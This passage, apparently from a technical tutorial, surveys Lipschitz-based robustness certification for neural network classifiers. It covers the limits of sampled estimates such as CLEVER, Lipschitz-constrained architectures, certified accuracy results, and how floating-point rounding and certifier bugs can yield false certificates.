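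ReLU networks don't meet the theorem's requirement. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, since it is constant on each linear region. The largest value therefore has a positive probability of being sampled. As the batches grow, their maxima all become equal to this value, so the limiting distribution has no spread. With smaller batches, the distribution of the maxima may look like a smooth curve, but the theorem doesn't imply that the curve's end point is the Lipschitz constant.

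Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects a distribution when the data differ too much from it. At the 5 percent level, the test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93 percent of images in every experiment, and usually for nearly all of them. This is weak evidence because the test compares the maxima with a curve fitted to those same maxima, which makes rejections rarer. The test also uses only the sampled gradients, while the error comes from gradients that the sampling missed.

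The fitted end point can also be too high, as it was on one of Jordan and Dimakis's two sets of networks, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Goodfellow's objection

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. His main construction rounds each input to one of a fixed number of levels before an ordinary network processes it. With 255 levels, the rounding barely changes the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the whole network as constant.

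A staircase function is outside CLEVER's stated scope because its jumps leave it with no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz, and the ramps can be made narrow enough that a sample is as unlikely as desired to land on one. For a CIFAR-10 image, CLEVER's default run draws about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps take up one ten-billionth of each step, the chance that none of those values falls on a ramp is about 85 percent.

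He also argued more broadly that finite precision turns every function on a computer into a step function, so no non-constant function computed there is strictly Lipschitz. Saturated sigmoid units can also have gradients that round to zero. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this happens, so a user can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

The developers replied on the code page *CLEVER*, by huanzhang12, that these comments were not applicable. They intend CLEVER for designers who know how their network works, and they compute gradients by automatic differentiation. Using automatic differentiation addresses part of the argument about computers, because it applies the chain rule to the layers' formulas and doesn't compare rounded outputs at neighbouring points, so rounding alone doesn't make every gradient zero. It doesn't address the ramp construction, where automatic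 differentiation correctly returns zero on the flat parts and the samples miss the rest.

Later in 2018, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) extended the method to handle steps such as rounding or image compression. The extended method runs the step forwards as usual but treats it as the identity when computing gradients. In tests on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet, the transformations no longer made the network look more robust. The average score against a random target class was 0.356 without any transformation, 0.262 with each colour channel reduced to 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

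This fixes masking steps that a designer can identify and that leave the image nearly unchanged. But the gradients then belong to the network without the rounding, so the score can be wrong for the network in use. Suppose an input between 0 and 1 is rounded down to a multiple of 1/8, and the score difference is the rounded value minus 0.1. At x = 0.126, the rounded value is 0.125 and the margin is 0.025. The substituted gradient is 1, so the claimed radius is 0.025. But reducing x by slightly more than 0.001 takes it below 0.125, so the rounded value drops to 0 and the prediction changes.

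The same paper proposes a second-order score for smooth activations, computed from the exact gradient at the image and a sampled estimate of the largest Hessian norm in the ball. The score uses the formula from the previous section with an estimate in place of the proven bound M, so it has the same weakness. On a tanh network for CIFAR-10 with random targets, the original score averaged 0.049 and the second-order score averaged 0.036, while the average attack distance was 0.264.

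Goodfellow's ramps prove that a good CLEVER score can be arbitrarily wrong even for a Lipschitz network, though they don't show how often ordinary networks behave this way. The DenseNet results show that CLEVER can give sensible numbers despite two common kinds of masking, but they provide no lower bound on the true radius.

### Guarantees about most of the ball

Some newer methods give a probability for what sampling may have missed. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents one, called PT-LiRPA. Linear bound propagation needs a range for each neuron's input, and PT-LiRPA uses the smallest and largest values observed at random points in the ball. These ranges are narrower than proven ones, so PT-LiRPA reports robust radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods.

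The underlying result is that, with probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the ball has values no greater than the largest of n samples. Covering 99.9 percent of the ball with 99 percent confidence therefore takes 4,603 samples. Marzari and colleagues state this probability for the whole range between the smallest and largest values, but it holds for only one end at a time. With n = 1, for example, the range is a single point and normally covers none of the ball. Covering both ends at once with the same confidence takes about 6,600 samples. For 1,000 neurons together and the same two percentages, their formula requires about 11.5 million samples per neuron.

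The guarantee leaves up to 0.1 percent of the ball unchecked, and an attacker can choose a point there. In the example with the narrow drop, the statement "at least 99.9 percent of points have slope 0" is true, but the remaining points have a slope of −1000. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't limit the size of violations, and they use extreme value theory to estimate that size. They present PT-LiRPA as a complement to proofs for cases where worst-case methods don't reach an answer.

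Such a guarantee makes more sense when the input changes are random. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) samples the noise and bounds a network's output by solving a convex optimization problem with p unknowns. If the number of samples is at least (2/ε)(log(1/δ) + p), then with probability at least 1 − δ, a new noisy input violates the bound with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and p = 1, this takes 11,211 samples, however many inputs the network has. The guarantee covers only typical noise, so it doesn't exclude adversarial examples.

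Researchers still use Lipschitz estimates that lack even this kind of guarantee. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests using Wood and Zhang's method to estimate a constant that its safety algorithm needs in advance. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses a similar fit to bound the error of a learned model of a robot's motion. Its safety guarantee depends on the reverse Weibull assumption, which it checks with the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

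### Legitimate uses of sampled gradients

A sampled gradient is useful when we need a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For example, Khromov and Singh used such lower bounds to put a limit on how loose the product bound, a proven upper bound, can be.

A single gradient can also show that an upper bound is invalid. LipSDP-Network returns 1 for the small network, but the gradient at x = 0.5 is 2. Luo and colleagues searched for large gradients to check the constants they had derived for activation functions in the same way. Searching with an optimizer usually gives a better lower bound than sampling random points. The value used must be a gradient that the search found, because CLEVER's fitted end point may exceed the true constant.

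The sampled lower bound with which Splittgerber starts branch and bound lets the exact search discard some cases earlier.

Sampling can also help compare models, but less reliably. On CIFAR-10, CLEVER ranked three versions of a convolutional network in the same order as Carlini and Wagner's attack did. On handwritten digits, the two disagreed. CLEVER gave a network with bounded ReLUs a higher average score than the ordinary network (0.833 against 0.721), but the attack found adversarial examples closer to the original images for the bounded version (a distance of 1.337 against 1.500). Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that bounding the ReLUs worked as a defence.

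Samples of the scores themselves can be part of a proof if a Lipschitz bound has been proved separately. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that Lipschitz continuity can turn finitely many samples of a deterministic system into a deterministic guarantee. For the small network, suppose we have proved that the constant is at most 2. The values of g at x = 1, 3 and 5 are 2, 4 and 6, so g is positive within distances of 1, 2 and 3 of those points. These intervals cover everything between 0 and 8, which proves the full robust radius of 3 at x = 3. With many inputs, covering a ball this way takes too many points. A grid with ten points per input has 10 billion points for ten inputs.

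## Networks trained so that their Lipschitz bound is tight

All the methods so far look for a better bound on a network that is already trained. One can instead keep the simplest bound, the product of the layer norms, and train the network so that this bound is small and nearly exact.

An ordinary network's product bound is enormous partly because nothing in training limits it. The earlier pair of inverse matrices, with no activation in between, has a product bound of 10, but two identity matrices compute the same function with a product bound of 1. If the loss includes the product bound, gradient descent can move towards the identity matrices without reducing accuracy. Kuang and colleagues expect most large networks to allow similar changes, because they have far more weights than they need.

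### An extra output for inputs without a certificate

GloRo networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, put the bound into the training loss by adding one output, written ⊥, to the scores. If j is the predicted class and ε the radius to certify, the new score is

y_⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all other classes i,

where Kᵢ is the product bound for score i. If ⊥ has the highest score, the network declines to answer. Otherwise the prediction is certified at radius ε. In the small network at x = 3, the scores are 6 and 2 and their constants are 2 and 1. For ε = 1 the new score is 2 + 3 = 5, so class A wins and has its certificate. For ε = 1.5 it is 6.5, and the network abstains.

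During training, ⊥ is one more class that is never the right answer. The usual classification loss then penalizes every image that the network misclassifies or fails to certify. The bounds Kᵢ depend on the weights, so gradient descent lowers the norms and widens the margins together. A few passes of power iteration are enough for each training step, since only the final bound has to be valid.

Leino and colleagues checked how tight the product bound had become by searching each trained network for its steepest point. The largest slope they found is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

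| Data | Product bound | Lower bound found | Product too large by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 times |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 times |

For the ordinarily trained ResNet50 described earlier, the same kind of gap was about 40 orders of magnitude.

On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network had a certified accuracy of 58.4 percent at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The best earlier deterministic method in the comparison reached 51.3 percent, although it used local bounds. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. If the true Lipschitz constant equaled its lower bound of 11.0, certified accuracy would be about 64 percent, so the remaining looseness in the upper bound lowers certified accuracy by at most six points.

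### Why ReLU wastes gradient norm

The other route is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product bound is then at most 1 before training starts, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. But the network's true constant can end up far below 1, which makes the bound loose again and the margins smaller than they need to be.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) uses the chain rule to show how these networks lose gradient norm. When every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can increase the gradient's norm during backpropagation, so if one layer reduces it, no other layer can restore it. A weight matrix shrinks the gradient along any direction whose singular value is below 1, which is why designers prefer orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. ReLU reduces the norm whenever a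 neuron is off, because it sets that entry of the gradient to zero.

The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To satisfy the constraint, we can use the hidden weights (1, −1)/√2 and the output weights (1, 1)/√2, which both have length 1. The network then computes |x|/2, which has half the slope of |x|, because one of the two neurons is always off.

No choice of weights avoids this. Anil and colleagues prove that a network is linear if its weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, its activation is a non-decreasing function applied to each neuron separately, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. With ReLU, this is because the gradient keeps its length only if every neuron that affects the output is on. In function-fitting experiments, *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) found that constrained ReLU networks did worse than sorting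 networks because the ReLU networks' actual Lipschitz constant fell far below 1.

MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs, and GroupSort, which extends this to larger groups, avoid the loss because they only rearrange the values, which preserves the gradient's length. With the same hidden weights, MaxMin turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 give |x| exactly.

Taking the absolute value of some neurons and leaving the others alone works too. The score difference g of the small network can be written as

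g(x) = ReLU(2 · [(√3/2)u − ½|v| + ¼]), with u = (√3/2)x and v = ½(x − 1).

The input weights (√3/2, ½) and output weights (√3/2, −½) each have length 1, so the product bound is just the factor of 2. This equals the true Lipschitz constant and certifies a radius of 2 at x = 3. The original ReLU version had a product bound of 3 even after the best rescaling.

### The expressiveness objection

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already argued that product-bounded ReLU networks are too restricted for good certificates. They first showed that Lipschitz bounds as such are not the obstacle. If points of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with constant 2/c classifies every point correctly and certifies it at radius c/2. For 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another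 class is at least 4.58 away, so radii of about 2.3 are possible in principle. (That function memorizes the data and would probably generalize badly, as they admit.)

The obstacle is that a small layer-wise product bound restricts the functions a ReLU network can compute. Huster and colleagues prove, for the maximum norm, that the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope along a straight line, plus the sizes of the first and last slopes, add up to at most twice the product bound. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product bound is at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine kinks has a total of 20, so its product bound is at least 10. Both functions have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Their experiments with digit classifiers are consistent with this limit, as stronger penalties on the product lowered accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified region,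 even on the training images.

(They extend the limit to the Euclidean norm on the grounds that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum norm. This is false: the column (1, 1) has a spectral norm of √2 and a maximum norm of 1. The theorem of Anil and colleagues does cover the Euclidean case, though it excludes only a perfectly tight bound.)

Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained sorting networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean certificates people use. They know of no such result for networks with several outputs.

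Adding a skip connection also overcomes ReLU's limitation, since it lets a layer compute x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed set. The objection to plain stacks of ReLU layers therefore does not extend to Lipschitz-bounded networks in general.

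### Two constructions

The convex potential layer generalizes −|x| to many neurons:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The usual rule for skip connections bounds its constant by 1 + 2 = 3. The slope restriction gives 1. Let the input change by Δx, the ReLU inputs by Δz = WᵀΔx and the ReLU outputs by Δh. Expanding the square and using ‖WΔh‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖Δh‖, we get

‖Δf‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − (4/‖W‖²) · Δh · (Δz − Δh).

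The last product is never negative because of the same constraint that LipSDP-Layer uses, so the output never changes by more than the input does. The related SLL layers replace ‖W‖² with a separate number for each neuron. Sandwich layers parametrize the weights that satisfy LipSDP's condition.

For an exactly orthogonal layer, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, start from any tall matrix V with independent columns and set

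W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The weight matrix is W = I − 2P, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of V's columns. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, WᵀW = I − 4P + 4P² = I. With V = (1, 2)ᵀ, for example, W is [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6]. W is orthogonal for any V, so training can adjust V freely. For a convolution, the same formula applies to the small matrix at each frequency. One such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric, but a deep network stacks many of them.

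In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) drop both the formula and the convolution. Their optimizer multiplies each orthogonal matrix by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the weights stay orthogonal up to small errors, which it removes once per epoch. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves every length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

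### Sines and cosines

Kuang and colleagues return to the first route, with a penalty on the product bound, but replace ReLU. Their activation turns each value v into the pair (cos v, sin v). Its derivative is (−sin v, cos v), which always has length 1, so no gradient is lost. It also removes the biases, which the product bound ignores, because

w · sin(v + b) = (w sin b) · cos v + (w cos b) · sin v.

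The bias becomes part of two ordinary weights, and neurons that would cancel appear as small weights. A trainable scale for each neuron serves the same purpose as the rescaling described earlier. Training minimizes the loss plus μ times the product bound, and regularly multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target.

They trained digit classifiers at ten target bounds between 10 and 100. The table shows the training loss at three of them.

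| Target bound | Sine and cosine | ReLU, same training | Sandwich | Convex potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The new network had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten targets, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three smallest. At a target of 100, even plain ReLU with the product penalty beat the semidefinite designs, so much of the gain there seems to come from the training method. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 percent for every method and target, and a lower training loss does not by itself show higher certified accuracy. The new network's advantage was clearer on autoencoders. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 1 in a learned norm, its training error was 12 to 24 percent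 below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks barely matched principal component analysis or did worse.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Brau and colleagues do not rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, available compute and target radius. The most recent networks in their October 2026 tutorial are BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, and LipNeXt. Both papers report results on CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm, with and without extra training images from a diffusion model. AOL, an older design that rescales the weights, is included for comparison.

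| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

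Data matters about as much as architecture for these networks. When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percent.

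On ImageNet, LipNeXt uses a separately trained network for each radius. LiResNet is an earlier Lipschitz-trained network.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
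| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads the best BRONet by half a point but has about 23 times as many parameters. Its lead at radius 1 is much larger, but over a far smaller network. Size does help, since quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

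These networks are still much less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary networks. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, GloRo training lowered clean accuracy from 85.7 to 77.0 percent on the same architecture. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76 percent of images correctly, compared with 57 percent for a LipNeXt about 80 times its size.

Lai and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy loss to limited capacity. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can't have a large margin at every training image, so their loss function shrinks toward zero for images whose margin is already large enough, which leaves more capacity for the rest. On ImageNet, adding this loss function to LiResNet raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 16.9 to 18.7 percent and clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Clean accuracy also falls as the training radius grows. Training LipNeXt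 for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers its clean accuracy from 57 to 41 percent.

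## Keeping the certificate valid in computer arithmetic

Training for a tight bound leaves less slack in a certificate to absorb numerical errors. The theorems behind the certificates assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Each rounding introduces a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) in double precision (float64), about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision (float32), a common format for running networks, and 1/2048 in half precision (float16).

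### Where the errors enter

Four parts of the calculation can go wrong.

- The norms of the layers may come out too low. Stopping power iteration early has this effect, and rounding can do the same even to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.
- A semidefinite solver may return an answer that slightly violates the matrix constraint, so the Lipschitz bound is too small.
- The network rounds when it computes its scores, both at the input being certified and at every other input in the ball.
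- Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz bound gives a quotient that the computer rounds up about half the time.

Errors in the scores are the hardest to handle. Suppose a network computes its score difference as (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 − 0.03. In real arithmetic this is x − 0.03, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the addition effectively rounds x to a multiple of 0.0625. At x = 0.032, the computed difference is 0.0325, and dividing by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius of 0.0325. The exact difference is only 0.002, and even a radius of 0.002 would be too large, because at x = 0.031, only 0.001 away, the computed difference is −0.03 and the prediction changes. The computed function is a step function, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant.

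### Repairing a solver's answer

Semidefinite solvers stop once they meet the constraints to within a tolerance. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) models this by allowing equations to be off by up to about 10⁻⁸ and eigenvalues to fall slightly below zero. The reported minimum can then be lower than the true one. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016), which bounds how many equal spheres can touch a central one, warns that the solver's value might therefore not be an upper bound.

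For the score difference g of the small network, LipSDP's optimum is ρ = 4 with neuron weights 1 and 2. Suppose a careless solver returns the same weights but ρ = 3.99. The matrix is then

[3.99, −2, −2; −2, 1, 1; −2, 1, 3],

and its smallest eigenvalue is about −0.002. The resulting bound, √3.99 ≈ 1.9975, is below the true constant of 2. At x = 0.5, where the margin is 1, it certifies a radius of 0.5006, but the scores tie at x = 0, only 0.5 away. We can repair the bound in three steps.

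1. Prove a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue. Adding 0.0021 to each diagonal entry gives a matrix whose leading determinants are 3.9921, about 0.0005 and about 0.001. All three are positive, so the new matrix has only positive eigenvalues, and the original has none below −0.0021.
2. Bound the effect of the violation. The inequality behind LipSDP can now fail by at most 0.0021 · (‖Δx‖² + ‖Δh‖²). The hidden weights (2, 1) have length √5, so ‖Δh‖² is at most 5‖Δx‖², and the failure is at most 0.0126‖Δx‖².
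3. Add 0.0126 to ρ, which gives 4.0026, and round its square root up to 2.0007. At x = 0.5, this certifies a radius of 0.4998.

With more hidden layers, the constant from LipDiff's penalty replaces the factor 1 + 5. This constant can be very large in deep networks. If it is 10¹⁰, a violation of 10⁻⁸ adds 100 to ρ. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025) describes a similar correction for another family of semidefinite programs. The correction is the eigenvalue violation times a factor that grows with problem size. More precise solvers reduce the violation, but as problems get larger, the growth of this factor eventually outweighs the reduction.

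Exact determinants of large matrices take too long to compute. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) starts from an approximate eigenvalue decomposition, multiplies the factors back together and bounds the difference between the product and the original matrix, with all rounding directed outwards. By Weyl's theorem, each true eigenvalue differs from its approximation by at most the norm of this difference.

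We can also keep the solver's neuron weights, discard its ρ and compute the smallest ρ that those weights allow, as ECLipsE's recursion does. In the example, this restores ρ = 4.

### Attacks on rounded radii

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples that exist only because of rounding. A linear classifier's certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so any attack that succeeds within that radius must depend on rounding. Their attack first perturbs the input straight towards the boundary by the full computed radius, then tries many perturbations that differ from the first only in the last digits.

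They counted successes in two ways. The weaker criterion uses the perturbation's length as computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some of the perturbations counted may lie just outside the radius. The stricter one requires a proven upper bound on that length to be within the radius.

| Target | Success, weaker criterion | Success, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | levels off near 50% | levels off near 5% |
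| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of digits | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
| Small network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer verifier | 15.8% | not tested |

For the two network verifiers, which don't use Lipschitz constants, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and then tested whether the verifier would certify a radius equal to the example's computed distance from the original input.

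The certified radius can be too large by only a tiny amount. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial change had a computed length of 333.6087764918924. An adversarial example just inside the radius makes the certificate false, although it is no more dangerous than one just outside.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius is unreliable because the error depends on the model and the data. With inputs and a bias of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths, the error in the computed radius reached the order of 1,000. Jin and colleagues instead recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that contains the exact value. Every operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and the certificate uses the lower end of the radius's interval. This reduced the success rate on random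 linear classifiers to zero under both criteria. The method accounts for rounding in the calculation of the radius, but not for rounding when the network evaluates other inputs in the ball.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A certifier's code can also contain ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program accepts an output vector at radius ε, every input that produces this output keeps its predicted class under any change of Euclidean length up to ε. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes they run in real arithmetic. It takes a few standard facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

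The program bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration on exact fractions. The fractions would grow longer with every multiplication, so the program truncates the entries to 16 decimal places after each step. If E is the part cut off, the norm before truncation is at most the norm after truncation plus ‖E‖, so the program adds an upper bound on ‖E‖. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x with (r + x/r)/2. An estimate that starts above the root never falls below it. For √2, which is about 1.414214, the estimates starting from 2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216.

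For the final layer, the program uses the length of the difference between the two classes' rows, as in the sharper certificate for pairs of classes. It then checks whether each score gap exceeds Kᵢⱼ · ε, which avoids a division that would need rounding. Tobler and colleagues compared the program with the original GloRo code on three GloRo-trained networks.

| Data and radius | Time to bound the norms | Certified by verified program | Certified by GloRo code |
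|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% |

Once it has the norms, the program takes about 8 milliseconds per output, regardless of the network's size.

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the GloRo code. The most serious is in the power iteration, which divides a vector by its length at every step. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero, and for layers with small weights this makes the computed norm far too low. To exploit this flaw, they took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes the network's outputs. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for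 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

Another flaw makes the code certify any input whose scores are all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The last flaw is that if the weights are close to the smallest numbers float32 can represent, rounding makes the computed Lipschitz constants zero and the code certifies everything. All three flaws need unusual weights or inputs, so they matter most when someone untrusted supplies the model or the data.

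### The network's own rounding

The verified program still assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the program's Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to cover rounding errors in practice. A search found 30 falsely certified inputs for each of the three networks running in float32, but only at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found no false certificates for test images at the radii in the table above.

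An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a bias of a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, as in the staircase example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, a search found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. With larger biases, 204 certificates failed on Fashion MNIST and 370, or 7.9 percent, on CIFAR-10.

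Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and separately bounds how far the computed scores can be from the exact ones. For a basic operation ∘, the error model is

computed(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u.

The term η is tiny and matters only for products and quotients close to zero. When a neuron adds n products in any order, the error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values.

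Let D be a bound on the error in a layer's input and r a bound on that input's exact length. Leaving out small terms for the biases and for η, the error in a ReLU layer's output is at most about

‖W‖ · D + (n + 1)u · ‖|W|‖ · (r + D),

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term carries the earlier error forward, and the second adds the layer's own rounding. Applying this layer by layer, for every input in the ball, leads to the condition

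computed margin − Kε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

E₀ is an upper bound on the error in the margin at the input, and E₁ is an upper bound on the error at any other point of the ball. In the staircase example, each is about 10⁶ · 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.06. Their sum exceeds the computed margin of 0.0325, so the certifier does not issue a certificate. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can overflow.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches found. A user can also run the network in float64 before deployment so that the certifier rejects fewer valid certificates. The certifier then replaces some worst-case quantities with measured ones, plus float64's small error bound. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for float32 networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics data set, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

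| Data | Ignoring network rounding | Worst-case rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are long relative to the certified radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the term Kε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

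Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours using exact fractions. Certifying each input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. A proof assistant has checked the theorems, but the Python program that implements them is unverified. Tobler's program is verified but doesn't account for the network's rounding, so neither certifier yet has a machine-checked guarantee for the whole calculation.

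### Precision, width and depth

When Murray's certifier accounts for the network's rounding, it accepts exactly the same test inputs in float64 as it would in real arithmetic, but it accepts none in float16. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so nu, the number of inputs times the unit roundoff, is 1.5 in float16, and the error allowed for a sum can exceed the sum itself.

In float32, the loss depends on the network and the data. On HIGGS, widening five hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised it from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, though using float64 measurements limited it to at most 1.4 points. Murray did not vary depth separately, but the error formula shows its likely effect. If every layer has a norm close to 1, an early error passes through almost unchanged and each new layer adds its own. If every norm is 2, an error in the first of ten layers can grow 512-fold by the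 last. The Lipschitz bound grows just as fast, so such a network would have small certified radii even without rounding.

These results assume standard rounding to the nearest representable number. They do not cover operations that the hardware fuses or accelerators that reduce precision internally. Such details can change a network's prediction. Szász and colleagues showed this by building networks with hidden behaviour that appears when the summation order or precision changes.

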